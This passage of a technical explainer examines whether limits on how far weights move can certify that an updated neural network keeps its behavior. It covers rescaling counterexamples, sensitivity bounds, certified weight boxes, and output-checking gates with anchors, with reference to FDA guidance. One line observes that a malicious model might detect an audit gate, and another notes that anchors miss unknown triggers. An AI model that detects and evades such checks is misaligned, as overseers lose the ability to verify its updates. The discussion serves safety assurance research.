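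For the two-weight network with $r = 0.001$ and $D = 100$, a factor of 200,000 is enough. The weights become $(200{,}000,\ 0.000005)$, and adding 0.001 to the second weight raises the output at $x = 1$ from 1 to 201.

A classifier's probabilities can't exceed 1, but the same kind of parameter change can bring the probability of any chosen class on $x^*$ as close to 1 as an attacker likes. In a transformer, the scaling between the up- and down-projections allows a similar construction. The final normalization limits the transformer's output scores, but a small parameter change in the last block can still make that block's output dominate the residual stream at that token.

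In the proof, the weights are chosen after the radius is fixed, so no L2 limit on parameter change, such as 0.01, is safe for every set of weights. The proof doesn't establish whether 0.01 is safe for a particular set.

### Relative limits

Dividing the distance by the norm of the whole model makes the problem worse. Suppose the limit is a fraction $\tau$ of the model's norm. Rescaling the unit by $s$ makes the norm at least $s\|w\|$, so the limit is at least $\tau s\|w\|$. Adding that much to the outgoing weight changes the output by $\tau s^2\|w\|h$, which grows with the square of $s$.

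A limit relative to each layer's norm, like the per-layer ratio it uses, still works when whole layers are rescaled, but fails when a single unit is. If the other units' outgoing weights have norm $A > 0$, the output layer's norm stays at least $A$ however small the rescaled unit's outgoing weights become. We can then add $\tau A$ to one of those small weights and stay within the limit, but this changes the output by $\tau A s h$, which again grows without bound as $s$ increases.

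The absolute-value network, $\mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(-x)$, shows all of these cases. Its output at $x = -1$ is 1. The table gives the output there after we raise the second outer weight as far as each rule allows, starting from the original weights, a copy with both units rescaled by 1,000, or a copy with only the second unit rescaled.

| Limit on the change | Original | Both units rescaled | Second unit rescaled |
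|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 in total | 1.01 | 11 | 11 |
| 1% of the whole model's norm | 1.02 | 14,143 | 10,001 |
| 1% of the layer's norm | 1.014 | 1.014 | 11 |
| 1% of each weight | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The limit on each weight passes both tests. In a network with $L$ layers, an update within this limit changes each path product by at most a fraction $(1+\tau)^L - 1$, and the path metric theorem uses this to bound the change in the output. But that bound is proportional to the path norm, which was about $10^{30}$ for ResNet-18.

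### Fixed weights and a sensitivity constant

Defenders of a cap can reply that a regulator approves one file, not every equivalent copy of it. For fixed weights $\theta_0$, suppose someone proves that

$$\|f_{\theta'}(x) - f_{\theta_0}(x)\| \le K\,\|\theta' - \theta_0\|$$

for every $\theta'$ within some distance of $\theta_0$ and every input $x$ in a stated set. The number $K$ is a sensitivity constant. Within that distance, a cap of $D/K$ guarantees that no output in the stated set changes by more than $D$. This certificate is valid for the exact weights in use, even though an equivalent copy has a different $K$.

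The difficulty in larger networks is finding a useful $K$. Gonon and colleagues quote a standard bound for fully connected ReLU networks with $L$ layers of width at most $W$:

$$\|f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta'}(x)\|_1 \le (W\|x\|_\infty + 1)\,W L^2 R^{L-1}\,\|\theta - \theta'\|_\infty.$$

Here $R$ is at least 1 and limits the size of every weight matrix in both networks. We can measure that size by the largest sum of absolute weights into any unit. For width 1,000, depth 10, $R = 1$ and inputs no larger than 1, the constant is

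$$1{,}001 \times 1{,}000 \times 100 \times 1 \approx 10^8.$$

An output tolerance of 0.1 then allows each weight to change by about $10^{-9}$. With $R = 1$ and 1,000 weights into each unit, a typical weight can't be much larger than 0.001. Numbers near 0.001 in the bf16 format are about 0.000008 apart, so a change of $10^{-9}$ is too small to move a weight of that size to the next number.

The bound is this strict partly because its norm adds up the changes in as many as 1,000 outputs. Gonon and colleagues' theorem lowers the constant to $10^7$ for updates that don't flip any signs. If we limit only the largest change in any single output, a layer-by-layer argument gives a constant of $LWR^{L-1} = 10^4$ and allows each weight to change by $10^{-5}$.

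However, $R = 1$ is a generous assumption. In a ReLU layer of width 1,000 with standard random starting weights, the absolute weights into each unit typically sum to about 36, and $36^9$ is about $10^{14}$. Even the most favorable of these constants then rises to about $10^{18}$. The certificate is logically sound, but for an ordinary deep network these general formulas allow only updates too small to be useful.

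### One interval for every weight

In *ElliCE*, Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026) study a practical use of weight intervals. When a model rejects a loan application, the bank can suggest a change to the applicant, such as asking for a smaller loan. That advice is useless if the bank retrains its model and the new version rejects the revised application. An existing method, Delta-Robustness, therefore looks for advice that works for every model whose weights lie within a fixed distance $\delta$ of the current ones.

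This guarantee is useful only if $\delta$ is neither too large nor too small. If $\delta$ is at least $\|W_2\|$, the size of the output layer measured as above, the interval includes a model whose output weights are all zero. When the final bias is negative, that model rejects everyone, so no advice can work for every model in the interval. But if $\delta$ is too small, the interval contains no models that differ noticeably from the current one. Turbal and colleagues therefore also require that, in each layer, some change within $\delta$ can move the output by at least $\gamma$ on some input.

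They prove that a two-layer ReLU network can meet both conditions while an equivalent copy can't meet them with any $\delta$. Multiply the first layer by $\alpha$ and divide the second by $\alpha$. The first condition now requires a new radius $\delta' < \|W_2\|/\alpha$. With inputs between −1 and 1, changing the first layer's weights and biases by at most $\delta'$ changes each hidden unit by at most $2\delta'$. The output layer may have changed as well, but its size is at most $\|W_2\|/\alpha + \delta'$. Changing the first layer therefore moves the output by at most

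$$2\delta'\left(\frac{\|W_2\|}{\alpha} + \delta'\right) < \frac{4\|W_2\|^2}{\alpha^2}.$$

Once $\alpha$ reaches $2\|W_2\|/\sqrt{\gamma}$, the right-hand side is at most $\gamma$ and the second condition fails. If $\|W_2\| = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, this happens at $\alpha \approx 6.3$. A factor of 6 or 7 is not extreme, so the argument that training never produces extreme rescalings is little help here.

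In experiments, Turbal and colleagues had to search very different ranges of radii for different types of model. The PROPLACE method also uses weight intervals.

| Method | Linear models | Small neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Delta-Robustness | 0.2 to 3.0 | 0.002 to 0.1 |
| PROPLACE | 0.2 to 6.5 | 0.02 to 0.5 |

For one network with two hidden layers of 32 units, PROPLACE began to fail at radii above 0.001. Turbal and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the scale of each model type's weights. The ranges don't separate the effect of weight scale from other causes, since the models also differ in depth, and ROAR, a third method that perturbs weights, needed no such adjustment.

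Delta-Robustness sometimes worked very well once its radius was tuned. The advice was tested on neural networks that were adversarially perturbed while their training loss stayed within a set limit. On one credit dataset, Delta-Robustness had a perfect robustness score of 1, compared with 0.95 for ElliCE. On a diabetes dataset, it scored 0.30, while ElliCE scored 1. A fixed interval can therefore be useful for one model even if its radius is meaningless for another.

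Turbal and colleagues suggest that separate radii for each layer or parameter might help. Their own method uses an ellipsoid of models with nearly the same training loss. It freezes all but the last layer and covers every $\theta$ for which

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \hat\theta)^\top H\,(\theta - \hat\theta) \le \epsilon,$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the current last layer and $H$ is the Hessian of its loss. If $z$ is the list of features going into that layer, the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid can give is exactly

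$$\hat\theta^\top z - \sqrt{2\epsilon\, z^\top H^{-1} z}.$$

For example, if $\hat\theta = 1$, $z = 1$, $H = 4$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the lowest score is $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$. Multiplying the feature by 10 gives $\hat\theta = 0.1$, $z = 10$ and $H = 400$, and the lowest score is still 0.9. The invariance is only approximate in practice, because the method adds a small constant to the diagonal of $H$ to make it invertible. The guarantee also doesn't cover an update to the frozen layers.

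### Certified boxes

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues replace the single radius with a separate interval for each weight. They choose a requirement on behavior, such as at least 90 percent accuracy on the original task, and search for a large box of weights around the approved model in which every model provably meets that requirement. Engineers can then train the model by any method, as long as they move any weight that leaves its interval back to the nearest end.

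Interval bound propagation can prove that a box is safe by calculating a range for every value in the network. If both weights in the two-weight network lie between 0.9 and 1.1, then at input 1 the hidden unit lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the output lies between $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ and $1.1 \times 1.1 = 1.21$. For a classifier, the method gives the correct class its lowest possible score and every other class its highest. If the correct class still scores highest, every model in the box classifies that example correctly. The calculation takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network once.

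The search alternates between enlarging the box and increasing a penalty for violating the requirement. It uses a smooth substitute for accuracy, because accuracy has no useful gradient. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then check the finished box against actual accuracy, and only this check produces the certificate.

The accuracy on a sample of test examples can differ from the accuracy on the whole population. They allow for this with Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least $1 - \beta$, the true error rate of any model in the box is at most

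$$\text{certified error on the sample} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of examples. At 99 percent confidence, the correction is 4.8 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 1.5 for 10,000. The examples must be a random sample from the population, and must not have helped to choose the box.

#### Results and frozen layers

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers that learned new classes in stages. On handwritten digits, they certified a small convolutional network, and its average accuracy was competitive with that of methods that offer no guarantee. On CIFAR-10, they trained a whole ResNet-18 on the first task but updated only its final classifier afterward.

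Further experiments applied the method to hate-speech detection and sentiment analysis. Language models that stayed fixed turned text into lists of numbers, and a linear classifier on top of them learned new datasets inside a certified box. The classifiers kept useful guarantees on the original dataset, and their accuracy on new datasets sometimes matched that of the uncertified comparison. These results are evidence that updates to a small component can be certified, but they don't show that updates to the language model itself can be.

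A valid box can also leave a model little room to learn. In one test on digits, a model confined to an ordinary certified box reached only 20 percent accuracy on its second task. Using some data from that task to choose which weights to leave free raised average accuracy to 73 percent, although results varied widely between runs. Larger boxes weren't necessarily better, because as the search went on, the box grew mostly along weights that barely affected the output, while the weights that the next task needed had almost no room to move.

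Deep networks make this harder because interval propagation doesn't account for errors that cancel. Suppose a unit's value lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the network adds one copy of it and subtracts another. The true result is always 0, but the method treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2.

This looseness compounds from layer to layer. In the randomly initialized layers of width 1,000 described above, about half the units are off for a given input, so an uncertainty in one layer's outputs grows by a factor of about 18 in the next layer's range, even though the signal stays about the same size. An uncertainty of 0.001 after the first layer becomes about 100 four layers later. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect their boxes to be wider in later layers, and warn that in sufficiently deep networks the early layers can become effectively frozen.

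#### Moving a box to an equivalent copy

Someone who rescales the approved model can rescale its box too. When $(1, 1)$ becomes $(1000, 0.001)$, the intervals from 0.9 to 1.1 become 900 to 1,100 for the first weight and 0.0009 to 0.0011 for the second. The new box contains the same functions, and interval propagation again gives outputs between 0.81 and 1.21 at input 1.

The guarantee would not hold if the engineers kept the old widths, because the second weight could then move by 100 times its own size. A rotation tilts the box, so separate limits on the new weights can no longer describe it, and the engineers would have to undo the rotation before checking an update.

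#### A box with no behavioral proof

Large language models can already be trained with each weight confined to an interval, but nobody has certified how the models behave within those limits. A 4-bit model file stores each weight as one of sixteen codes, and every number in a certain interval rounds to the same code. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) use these intervals as limits in *In-Cell Learning*. They keep each weight inside its interval during training, so rounding the updated weights reproduces the released file exactly. They checked this for as many as 24 billion weights at once.

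Behavior changed substantially inside these boxes. The updates taught several released models 83 to 99 percent of a set of new facts. Random changes at a quarter of the allowed size had little effect, raising one model's perplexity from 11.34 to 11.39. But when Liu and colleagues took a training run that had already gone badly wrong and moved its weights back into their intervals, the resulting model had a perplexity of about 2.1 million, even though every weight still rounded to its original code.

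The box that Liu and colleagues define guarantees that the original file can be recovered, so an update can be undone. They don't claim that tests of the released model apply to the updated one. Random samples from the box would have made it look as if staying inside it also preserved the model's behavior.

### Checking outputs before accepting an update

A regulator could instead require a check on each proposed update after training. *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors* (Ariq and Shahid, 2026) describes a gate that compares the old and new models on stored inputs, called anchors, which training never uses. The gate tries several points on the line between the old weights and the proposed ones. It accepts the largest step for which the KL divergence from the old model is at most $\epsilon$ on every anchor.

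The check itself depends only on outputs, so rescaling either model doesn't affect it. To say anything about other inputs, Ariq and Shahid need two more assumptions. The first is that every protected input lies within a distance $\rho$ of some anchor, where distance may refer to the inputs or to a fixed internal representation of them. The second is that the divergence changes by at most $c$ per unit of that distance. The divergence on every protected input is then at most

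$$\epsilon + c\rho,$$

because moving from an input to its nearest anchor changes the divergence by at most $c\rho$.

Both assumptions are hard to meet. Suppose we need 1,000 small regions to cover the protected inputs, and the rarest has a probability of one in a million. The theorem requires about 10 million random anchors to be 95 percent sure of reaching every region. Engineers can add known dangerous cases as anchors, but that doesn't help with an unknown trigger.

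The constant $c$ can also be large. For a linear classifier that ends in a softmax, they show that it is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|W\| + \|W'\|\big)\big(\|W - W'\|\,B + \|b - b'\|\big),$$

where $W$ and $W'$ are the old and new weight matrices, $b$ and $b'$ are the biases and $B$ limits the length of the input. If both matrices have norm 10, their difference has norm 0.1, $B$ is 10 and the biases haven't changed, the formula gives $c \le 10$. Anchors within 0.5 of every input then add up to 5 nats to the guarantee, 100 times a budget of 0.05.

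Weight distance is one term in this formula, which belongs to a proof about a particular pair of models. The guarantee can still depend on how a network represents its inputs. For example, scaling up one internal feature and compensating in the next layer's weights can increase $\rho$ without changing any output.

Ariq and Shahid tested the gate by training a linear classifier to recognize six physical activities from the smartphone sensor data of five groups of people in turn. With a budget of 0.05 nats, the gate reduced average forgetting from 1.01 percentage points to zero, but lowered final accuracy from 93.0 to 88.5 percent. A classifier that never changed after the first group also had zero forgetting, with 84.4 percent accuracy. Ariq and Shahid didn't estimate $\rho$ or $c$, so the experiment supports the check on the anchors but not the guarantee beyond them. They also limit their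 claims to accidental changes, since a malicious model might detect the audit.

Small accepted changes can add up. If a model makes one decision and earns a reward between 0 and 1, a divergence of at most 0.005 nats on every input limits the change in its expected reward to 0.05. After 20 updates, each compared only with the previous version, the limits add up to 1, which is the full range of the reward, so they no longer rule out any change. Ariq and Shahid therefore recommend also comparing the current model with a fixed earlier version. A certified box around the first approved model avoids the problem because every later version has to stay in the same box.

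### What the FDA asks for

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues present certified boxes as a possible way to satisfy the FDA, which they say allows planned updates only if manufacturers can show in advance that the updates are safe. The FDA's emphasis is somewhat different on the page for its August 2025 guidance, where it says that an authorized plan can spare a manufacturer a new marketing submission for each modification in the plan. The manufacturer still needs to run the tests that the plan describes.

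In the December 2024 version of its full guidance, the FDA recommends that the plan include a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate, each linked to a particular performance evaluation. The plan should also cover data management, retraining and update procedures, and state how often updates will happen and whether they will be the same on every device. If a manufacturer makes a planned change without following the agreed methods, it will probably need a new submission.

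A distance limit could have a place in such a plan. For devices that update automatically, the FDA says it may help to set boundaries or guardrails on the range of updates. A certified box could be one of these guardrails, and an uncertified cap might at least stop a training run that has gone wrong, but neither would replace the performance evaluation. The guidance is nonbinding, so a manufacturer can propose another approach if it meets the legal requirements for safety and effectiveness.

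### From a distance limit to an assurance argument

For the hospital with the self-updating diagnostic model, a statement that the weights have moved by less than $r$ would have to become something like this: starting from this exact file, every model whose weights stay in these intervals classifies at least 92 percent of scans from this population correctly, with 99 percent confidence. To support that statement, the hospital would need to add several things to the limit:

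- **The approved file and its format.** The argument has to identify the exact weights, the coordinates in which the limits apply and the number format, since a compressed copy can behave differently.
- **A requirement that reflects the harm.** If 5 percent of scans show cancer, a model that misses every cancer can still be 95 percent accurate. The hospital would need a separate requirement for the share of cancers that the model detects, and enough cancer cases to certify it.
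- **A proof that connects the weights to the requirement.** This could be a sensitivity constant or an interval calculation, but it has to cover every model the limit allows. Measurements of past updates can help engineers choose a limit, but they can't replace the proof.
- **A rule for later updates.** Every new version must stay within the original region, or the hospital must certify a new region around it.
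- **Evidence about current patients.** A certificate based on old scans says nothing about images from a new scanner or a different group of patients.

The last item limits how much testing even a perfect certificate could replace. Hospitals update diagnostic models largely because their patients and equipment change. A certified box can show that an update preserves performance on the old cases, but the hospital still has to test whether the updated model works on the new ones.
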